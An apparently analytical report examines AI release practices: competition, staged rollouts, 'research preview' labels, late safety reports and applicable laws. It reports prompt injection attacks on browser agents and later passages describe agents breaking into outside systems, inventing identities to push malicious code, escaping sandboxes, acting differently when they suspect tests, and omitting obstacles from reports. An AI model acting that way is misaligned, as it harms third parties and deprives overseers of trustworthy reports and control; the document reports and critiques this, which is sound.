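On this reasoning, competition should do the most damage where failures are hard to see. The cases fit fairly well. Bove reported that a factual error in a promotional video for Bard cut the market value of Google's parent company by more than $100 billion within days, and Microsoft capped Bing's conversations ten days after launch. ChatGPT's image leak, which a user would never notice, stayed open for 273 days after plugins launched and then received a partial fix. Three examples can't prove the point, especially since Bing's problem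 may have been dealt with sooner partly because capping conversations is easier than explaining a leak to a product manager.

Competitors can also agree to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, names five conditions that make this more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to keep their side of the bargain.
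- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it turns out to be the only careful one.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cheating while the others are careful.
- **Shared downside:** all of them suffer if nobody is careful.

Google must have thought it had a great deal to lose by being cautious in December 2022, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten a search business worth $149 billion. Companies have more reason to cooperate on prompt injection, because a large theft through one company's agent could frighten customers away from all of them. An agreed maximum attack success rate, measured by the same outside testers, would reduce both what careful companies risk losing and what careless ones could gain. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.

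### Rivals in written policy

Two companies have since added provisions about competitors to their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the provision still drew criticism.

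In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of risk (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is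 contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

The first of these commitments closely resembles the leader's choice in the model, where safety depends on the size of the lead. It openly acknowledges the competitive pressure, but it offers the least protection when the race is closest. The argument also has a weakness familiar from arms races, since each company can make it about the others and has to judge for itself how far ahead it is.

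Both policies concern severe or catastrophic harm, and they came too late to explain the launches of plugins, Bing or Claude's first computer tool. But they show, in the companies' own words, that OpenAI and Anthropic consider a rival's behaviour a legitimate reason to change their own safeguards.

### Delays and the wish for feedback

Companies have also delayed products when waiting must have put them at a disadvantage, which competition alone can't explain. OpenAI postponed its voice mode in 2024, and Anthropic kept Claude in Chrome in limited or preliminary release for about a year. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

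OpenAI's voice delay is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the company had already shown the product publicly. A company can announce a product in time to compete for attention and release it later, when it's ready or at least readier. Google did something similar with Bard. Rivalry may therefore influence announcements more than releases, and its effect on safety is better judged by the date when the first users got access.

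The companies often say they launch early because they need feedback from real users. Altman and several Microsoft executives defended Bing this way, and some Google employees believed that new technology would improve faster in public use. The need for feedback is a good reason to release an unfinished product to some users, but it doesn't explain why Google lowered its standards for release in the weeks after ChatGPT, or why OpenAI would release a model earlier than planned after Gemini 3. A company that launches to learn should also act on the reports it receives, which Microsoft and OpenAI didn't always do. The desire for feedback also overlaps with competition, since the company with the most users gets the most feedback and can use it to pull further ahead.

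Some of the time that competition saved at Google had been going to bureaucracy rather than safety work. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models, and experimented with other companies' AI while they looked for a way through the bureaucracy. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbot, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. LaMDA's long wait kept an unreliable chatbot away from the public, but limiting engineers' access to a model also limits how many people test it.

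## Do staged rollouts shorten the lag?

Companies accused of rushing often reply that they release products in steps, for example to testers, then paying users, then everyone. Such a staged rollout rarely speeds up a mitigation. It can limit how many people are exposed until the mitigation is ready, but only if the developer waits for it before expanding access. In 2023, OpenAI held back GPT-4's image input until the model refused to identify people. But in 2019, it released the full version of its text generator GPT-2 even though its detector for machine-written text was well short of the accuracy OpenAI had said was necessary.

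### What a stage can do

A small first stage limits how many people a failure can hurt. It can also reveal failures that testers missed, and it gives the developer time to work on a mitigation. That time helps users only if the developer expands access based on results rather than a fixed schedule.

Suppose a company gives a product to 1,000 people and plans to open it to a million on day 30. On day 10 a user finds a serious flaw that takes 60 days to fix. If the company keeps to its date, a million people use the flawed product for 40 days, which is 40 million user-days. If it waits for the fix, 1,000 people use it for 70 days, which is 70,000 user-days. The fix ships on day 70 either way, so the safety lag is 70 days when counted from the first release. Counted from the wide release, the lag is 40 days if the company keeps to its date and zero if it waits. Anyone who quotes a lag for a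 staged product should say which launch it counts from.

OpenAI didn't wait with ChatGPT plugins, which it opened to the public without fixing the image leak that Rehberger had already reported.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as happening gradually or over "a predetermined amount of time". A fixed schedule is easier to plan around, and it keeps a condition nobody can meet from delaying a product forever. But according to the same paper, substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so a fixed schedule can easily end before the research does.

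A leak can also cut a staged rollout short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days. A company can't take back downloaded weights the way it can switch off an online service.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it was worried about misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. It also reported that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

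*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, says OpenAI hoped staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), likewise presents the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers considered articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies.

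The main technical defence would have been a program that recognises machine-written text. In August OpenAI wrote that such a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. If a machine wrote 10,000 of a million forum posts, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

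By November, OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI said the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone, but still released the full model.

OpenAI's schedule influenced that decision more than any research result did. In August it had planned to release the full model "in a few months" by default, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Others had since released larger models, but OpenAI said in its November post that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example to study.

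OpenAI did report that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the previous size, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The credibility scores are useful evidence, but the lack of known misuse is weaker evidence because people ran the downloaded models on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more coherent, so the lack of known misuse of a smaller model over the summer was only mildly reassuring about the full one.

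Waiting longer might not have helped much. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it considered detection a long-term problem. Researchers learned a good deal about the risks during the nine months, and the staged release encouraged a few other developers to do the same with their models, but it didn't produce a defence that OpenAI considered adequate.

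### GPT-4's image input

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said the model could interpret pictures but that this feature was "not publicly available". OpenAI first provided the feature to one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers.

One danger was that somebody would photograph a stranger and ask the model who it was. The model recognised mostly public figures, according to a July article in Deccan Herald, but OpenAI also worried that it would misidentify people or make claims about their gender or emotions. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company was working out how to address these concerns before a wide release. In the meantime, OpenAI obscured faces in testers' pictures.

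Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the feature between March and early August, and by September the group had grown to 16,000. More than 1,000 other testers used it over three months. OpenAI examined samples of their traffic for requests to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. It used the results to improve its tests and the model's refusals.

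The wide release began on 25 September, 195 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model now refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person, and that its accuracy at naming people had fallen to 0%. The safety lag for this harm was therefore zero, counting from the wide release. Speed was another reason for the wait. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in March that the company was still trying to make the feature faster. Some Bing users had received the feature by July, with faces blurred.

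The caution hurt the people who needed the feature most. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, had already been using descriptions of faces when he lost them, and he felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the missing descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" and stressed that users wanted a description, not a name. OpenAI said it was designing a way to describe faces without naming people.

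Testers also found everyday mistakes. One said the system had confidently listed a dish that wasn't on the menu. Testers noticed fewer and milder errors over the months, but Be My Eyes still warned them not to rely on the feature for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street.

### What a clean pilot proves

A pilot with no failures in n sessions only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

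| People in the pilot, 20 sessions each | Sessions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1,500 |
| 16,000 | 320,000 | 1 in 107,000 | 94 |

The real number of failures could be far lower, or zero. But to rule out more than ten failures in 10 million sessions, a company would need a pilot of 3 million sessions with no failures. That would take 150,000 people with 20 sessions each, which is more or less a product launch.

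Even these bounds are optimistic, because one person's 20 sessions tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than 20 sessions by different people. In the extreme case, where each person either always or never triggers the failure, the pilot of 1,000 people provides only 1,000 independent observations. The bound then rises to 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 failures in 10 million sessions.

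People also have to notice a failure and report it. A blind user can't easily check a description against the photograph. If users report only one failure in ten, a pilot of 20,000 sessions with no reports is consistent with up to about 15,000 failures in 10 million sessions, compared with 1,500 if they report every failure.

Small pilots also provide little evidence about rare conditions. About 1% of Bing's chats had 50 or more messages. A pilot of 20,000 sessions with the same mix would include about 200 such chats, and if none of them failed, the failure rate in long chats could still be as high as 1.5%. If testers deliberately held 20,000 long chats without a failure, that upper bound would fall to 0.015%. A pilot can reveal conditions nobody thought of, but once a developer suspects a particular one, targeted testing is far more efficient.

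### Why attackers wait

The calculation assumes that people will behave the same way after launch as they did in the pilot, but attackers don't. Planting instructions on a web page takes the same amount of work whether 1,000 or 10 million people have an agent that might read the page, so a small pilot is hardly worth attacking.

Suppose an agent obeys every planted instruction it reads, but only one pilot session in 100,000 contains one. A pilot of 20,000 sessions will include 0.2 attacks on average, so the agent has an 82% chance of finishing it without a failure. After the launch, attackers start targeting the agent, and one session in 1,000 contains a planted instruction. Over 10 million sessions the agent obeys 10,000 of them, although the clean pilot seemed to rule out more than 1,500 failures.

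The plugins partly fit this pattern, since Rehberger's email demonstration followed soon after their public release. But he was a researcher, not a criminal, and he had found the image leak earlier, so this is only one suggestive case.

A developer can avoid the problem by running the attacks itself, as Anthropic did when it measured attack success rates for its Chrome pilot. The result then depends on the quality of the attacks and hardly at all on the number of pilot users.

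### Restricted and withheld models in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model was good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 the company gave a preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it offered the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Mythos stayed restricted.

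Later that month Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because of a US export control order (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). It restored access by 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls without explaining why, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Neither change was based on a published safety result. The episode also showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all users at once.

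The November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still separate products, though they share one underlying model. In Fable, classifiers block risky requests about hacking and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in Firefox.

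This arrangement may work better than a sequence of stages when the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, because defenders don't have to wait until the model is safe for everyone. It depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers and on Fable's classifiers catching dangerous requests. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and that its safeguards were just as robust. The drop in blocked requests doesn't confirm that the safeguards are as robust, because a classifier could block fewer requests by being either more accurate or more lenient.

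OpenAI split access in a similar way with GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for hacking. It limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the release in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model had got worse in two respects and didn't meet the conditions for release (etnet, *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型*, 2026).

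Here OpenAI clearly let a test result override a planned date while it was competing hard with Anthropic. But it was also under scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a model that ignored its limits would have been especially embarrassing that autumn. OpenAI might have decided differently in a year when it faced less scrutiny.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is uncomfortably close to one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The new version may still be much better than the cancelled one, but outsiders can't easily judge that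 without knowing what score OpenAI required.

### What each developer required

| Case | What the developer limited | Condition for wider access | Published beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Size of the model | No alarming findings or misuse for a few months | Yes, without a threshold |
| GPT-4 image input | Number of users | Concerns about faces dealt with | The concerns, but no refusal rate |
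| Claude Mythos | Which customers get it | Safeguards for a public version | No threshold reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber features | None reported | No threshold reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole release | Better adherence to limits and clearer reports to users | Only after the model had failed |

The only numerical target in these cases concerned GPT-4's image input. OpenAI wanted the system to refuse every request in a test set of harmful text prompts converted into screenshots, and the system did. OpenAI disclosed the target in the system card on the day of the wide release, after meeting it, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have delayed the release if the system had fallen short.

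Companies have some reason not to publish a threshold, since the right number may change as they learn more and staff may improve the score without making the product much safer. Outside testers would reduce the second problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends audits during a staged release and a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. The UK AI Security Institute and two other outside groups tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, which covers part of the paper's proposal.

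### What stages miss

Some harms take longer to develop than a typical stage lasts. OpenAI's eight-week voice alpha, for example, left little time to study emotional attachment. Other harms fall on people who aren't in the pilot, such as strangers identified from photographs, who have no way to report it.

Internal tests also become a less reliable basis for holding a model back if the model can detect that it's being tested. In more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI also reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2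 Astra. This is an argument for a small first stage with real users, whose ordinary work is less likely to look like a test.

A staged rollout limits who can use a model, so it can't prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own hacking evaluations. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes an earlier case, in which an OpenAI agent assigned to research Australian health spending got into a government statistics portal and three other government systems. The UK institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs of its own cybersecurity trials. In one of the worst runs, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer.

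For harms like these, the first stage of a rollout begins when a model gets internet access, whoever is using it. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The restriction makes another break-in during training much less likely, but OpenAI will also learn less about how a model behaves on real websites before customers use it there.

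## What does calling a product a research preview change?

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have since used the same label, or others such as "preview", "experimental" and "beta", for products with between a thousand and many millions of users. Google postponed safety documentation because of the label. The label probably does little to limit a company's duties under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, though no court seems to have ruled on this. Nobody appears to have measured whether it makes users more careful.

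### From free trial to subscriber benefit

OpenAI (2022) wrote that ChatGPT was free to use "during the research preview" and that the company wanted feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI also called the release a step in its iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems early and in stages to learn from real use. Sam Altman said a million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. By March 2023 OpenAI was offering plugins to paying subscribers, which made it hard to separate the research from the business.

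Microsoft's new Bing was also a free preview, though Microsoft announced a smartphone version after only 15 days.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. People could use it through Google AI Studio, a developer tool, or the paid Gemini Advanced plan, according to Promptfoo's *Model Security & Safety Evaluation* (2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists an experimental version from March, a preview version from May and a later, generally available version.

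Most of the dates for Anthropic's products come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to 12 November 2026.

| Product | First users | Label began | Label ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A limited group | 23 January 2025 | 17 July 2025, when OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent | 175 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Developers and paying subscribers | 25 March 2025 | By 27 June 2025 | Up to 94 days |
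| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers | 26 August 2025 | August 2026 | About a year |
| Claude Cowork | Max subscribers with a Mac | 12 January 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 87 days |
| Computer use in Cowork and Claude Code | Pro and Max subscribers | 23 March 2026 | Not announced by 12 November | At least 234 days |
| Claude Duet | Pro and Max subscribers | 21 October 2026 | Not announced by 12 November | At least 22 days |

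Research previews were free in 2022, but by 2026 they often required a subscription. Anthropic extended Cowork, its agent for office work, from the Max plan to the cheaper Pro plan after four days. A month later, it listed Cowork, still a research preview, as one of the three products in a new enterprise subscription.

The label also applies to the product rather than the capability. Anthropic released computer use to developers as a beta in October 2024, then to subscribers as a research preview 17 months later. When Cowork became generally available in April, its computer use feature was still a preview, so customers could easily use finished and unfinished parts of the same program without knowing which was which.

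"Research preview" has described a product with 1,000 users and one with 100 million, so the label doesn't indicate how many people a failure could affect. Anthropic's release notes don't include user numbers for Cowork, computer use or Duet.

### Does the label lower the standard?

The label seems to have been part of Google's plan for Bard. Employees told Bloomberg that after ChatGPT's debut, the company's leaders decided that if Google called its new products "experiments", the public might forgive their shortcomings. This account describes how Google expected the public to react, and it doesn't show that the label changed any test. But the leaders then launched Bard against the advice of their own reviewers.

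Anthropic openly held its Chrome extension to a lower safety standard for the pilot than for general release. It wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced the pilot, that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before general availability. About one in nine planted attacks still worked in its tests, a rate Anthropic considered too high for general release but acceptable for 1,000 people. It also asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

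A lower standard can be reasonable for a small group if the group stays small until the product improves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show that the company expanded the pilot to 10,000 people after three weeks and admitted the rest of the waitlist two weeks later. If the new users encountered planted attacks as often as the first ones, Anthropic would have had to cut the attack success rate from 11.2% to about 1.1% to keep the tenfold expansion from increasing successful attacks. The notes for the day of the tenfold expansion describe longer workflows and saved shortcuts, but no new safety measurement.

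Preview products can also be stricter than finished ones. OpenAI tuned Operator's refusals to be "especially cautious" for the first release and presented its refusal of high-stakes tasks as a measure for "this early stage". Anthropic's extension had to ask for approval more often during the pilot than after general availability. Both companies knew their defences were incomplete at launch and partly compensated by limiting what the product could do.

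The computer use preview of March 2026 gave the model more freedom than Operator had a year earlier. VentureBeat reported that Claude could click, type and open applications on a user's Mac while the user was away from the desk, whereas Operator had paused on sensitive sites when the user looked away. Models had become harder to mislead in the meantime, so the newer product may have been safer even with less supervision. Both were called research previews, so users couldn't tell from the label which was safer.

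A trial can also escape a safety check altogether, as Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India did.

### Do people heed the warning?

In ChatGPT's original notice, which survives in a copy that a user saved, OpenAI warned that the system might produce misleading or offensive content, said it was "not intended to give advice" and asked people not to share sensitive information. These warnings are more useful than the label "research preview", which only suggests that the product is unfinished.

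No published experiment seems to have tested whether notices like this change what people do. Someone can take the warning seriously and still ask for a birthday poem, so ChatGPT's growth doesn't settle the question. A company could test this fairly cheaply by showing the notice to a random half of its new users and comparing how many in each half connect their email account or let the agent work unsupervised.

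Without such a test, there are reasons to expect a small effect. People usually see the notice when they sign up, but they encounter the danger later, in a particular web page or email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned that tired users will approve unsafe actions even with the request in front of them, and a notice they read a month earlier seems likely to have less effect. But the first people to join a waitlist may be more knowledgeable than average, and so more careful.

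The people at risk may also never see the label. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that monitors channels in the workplace chat service Slack and can act on its own. Quartz (2026) reported that it was a research preview for enterprise customers, though Anthropic's launch-day release note doesn't use the term. An employer that signs up accepts the label on behalf of everyone in the channel, including colleagues who may never have heard of it.

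Restrictions are more dependable than warnings in a research preview. Anthropic advised testers not to use the Chrome extension for financial matters and also blocked it from financial services sites. The block worked even for people who hadn't read the advice.

### Late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a card, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI institute for testing, and Google had not answered.

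Nolan and Kahn argued that the missing report appeared to break several of Google's promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the best existing ones, covering safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial test results. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google could say it didn't have to publish a report yet if "experimental" meant that the model hadn't had a major public release, but that would be a strained reading, since the company was already offering the model to subscribers and advertising it as its most capable.

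Google published the first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card explained that Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family and would publish the next one only after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon". By 9 May Google had removed that promise from the card's introduction, perhaps because the company had already kept it.

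*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or that it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all users had the model.

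Google's statement of 2 April and its written policy both favour the second explanation. That explanation is less alarming, but outsiders still cannot check a model that the public is already using. For Google, the label did postpone documentation. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

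Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair if Google did test the model first, as it claims. But Google could decide when others saw its test results, a choice carmakers don't usually have with their crash tests.

OpenAI's record shows that a research preview can launch with its documentation on time. OpenAI launched Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025 and published its system card the same day. Ten days later, it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but didn't publish the system card until later in February. Nolan and Kahn's report on the delay included no explanation from OpenAI.

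A company can also give other reasons for not publishing a safety report. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not release one for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a safety report.

### What the laws say about previews

None of the three laws gives "research preview" a legal meaning. How they apply depends on what the company has done with the system or model, so the label matters much less than the terms on which people get access.

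The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The Act defines placing on the market as first making something available in the EU, which includes supplying it for use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 25 adds that a product of exempt research must comply with the relevant rules once it reaches the market. Article 3 similarly excludes general-purpose models only while developers use them for research or prototyping before that point.

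A paid preview open to the public in Europe would therefore almost certainly be on the market. A company could argue that a free preview isn't a commercial activity, but that would be hard to maintain about a product like ChatGPT. The company also couldn't easily describe the preview as a test, because the Act's exemption for testing excludes tests in real-world conditions. The Act has separate rules for those, which it treats as temporary trials with approval from the authorities, and an open-ended subscription doesn't look much like one. The Act also exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but an agent that orders groceries for its users serves another purpose too.

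In the United States, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to produce a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model. National Law Review lists this duty among those already in effect. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and this definition does not distinguish between free and paid access.

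One exception might cover previews. A developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. It clearly covers a security firm hired to attack the model. It fits a public preview badly, because subscribers pay for an agent to get their own work done, even if the company also learns from them.

A pilot like Anthropic's with its first 1,000 users is hard to classify because the definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The company wanted to find out which protections worked, while the users presumably wanted help with their calendars and expenses. It's hard to see evaluation as the primary purpose of giving the original ChatGPT to 100 million people, though a company could argue that it was, since the notice gave feedback as the goal.

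New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition and exception, almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, so it might settle the question before a court does.

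No court or regulator appears to have decided how any of these provisions applies to a public preview. On the most natural reading, all three laws cover a paid public preview if the model or system is of a type they regulate. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish a transparency report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by launch day, assuming training took more than the law's threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

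Even so, these American laws would reveal little about most of the harms in products like Cowork. The duty to publish applies when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but a company can give an existing model access to a mailbox without changing the model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that forwards one customer's email to a thief falls far below that threshold. A company could therefore comply fully and on time without publishing an attack success rate.

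The label might matter more in an ordinary claim for damages, where the company could argue that it had warned the customer. Whether that argument would work for AI previews also seems undecided.

### A label with a condition attached

At its best, a preview label states the risk honestly, and the company promises to keep the label until it meets a published condition. The Chrome pilot came closest, because Anthropic published attack success rates and wanted them "much closer to zero" before a wider release. When Anthropic dropped the label a year later, it said its improved defences gave it the confidence to do so.

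However, the condition set no numerical threshold, and it controlled when the label came off more than who could use the extension. By 18 December 2025, Anthropic had opened the extension to every paid plan as a "beta", more than seven months before general availability. Many subscribers could therefore install it while anyone who saw the label's removal as a sign of safety was still waiting.

A number alone wouldn't have been enough, because a low success rate for familiar attacks doesn't guarantee a low rate for new ones, as Anthropic's change of tests showed. The condition would also have to require tests with new attacks, preferably run by an outside tester, and set a date for the company to report whether it had met the condition, so that the label couldn't stay on indefinitely.

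A notice for a browser agent might read: "In an outside firm's test last month, this agent followed 3% of planted instructions. Don't use it while signed in to your bank. We will not admit more users until a new test puts that rate below 0.5%, and we will publish the next result by 1 June." A user could use this to decide whether to connect an email account, and anyone could check on 1 June whether the company had kept its promise.

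## Could the safety research have come first?

Much of the safety research could have come first. Microsoft could have discovered Bing's hostility, and OpenAI could have limited the damage from plugins, without a public launch. But nobody could have shipped an agent that reliably resisted planted instructions in 2023 or 2024, because the techniques didn't exist. A six-month delay would have helped only if a company had used it for research. OpenAI and Anthropic say that early releases are part of doing this research. Most of the progress they have measured since then came from their own testing, which weakens the claim, though the launches may have given them a reason to fund that testing.

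### The case for releasing early

OpenAI set out its reasons in two essays in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. By deploying weaker versions first, a company can learn from its mistakes instead of having only "one shot to get it right". People and governments also get time to work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without experience.

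OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published 13 days after plugins launched, says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because OpenAI can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. OpenAI had some evidence for this from two years of giving developers access to GPT-3 and other models, when misuse often took different forms from the ones it feared most. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* also says that laboratory experiments aren't enough.

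Neither of the 2023 essays rules out waiting. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, and said some other systems might need longer. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment shifted.

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it argued that waiting to add the skill until a model could already contribute to a catastrophe would be riskier. Releasing it while models needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards would let the company "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high".

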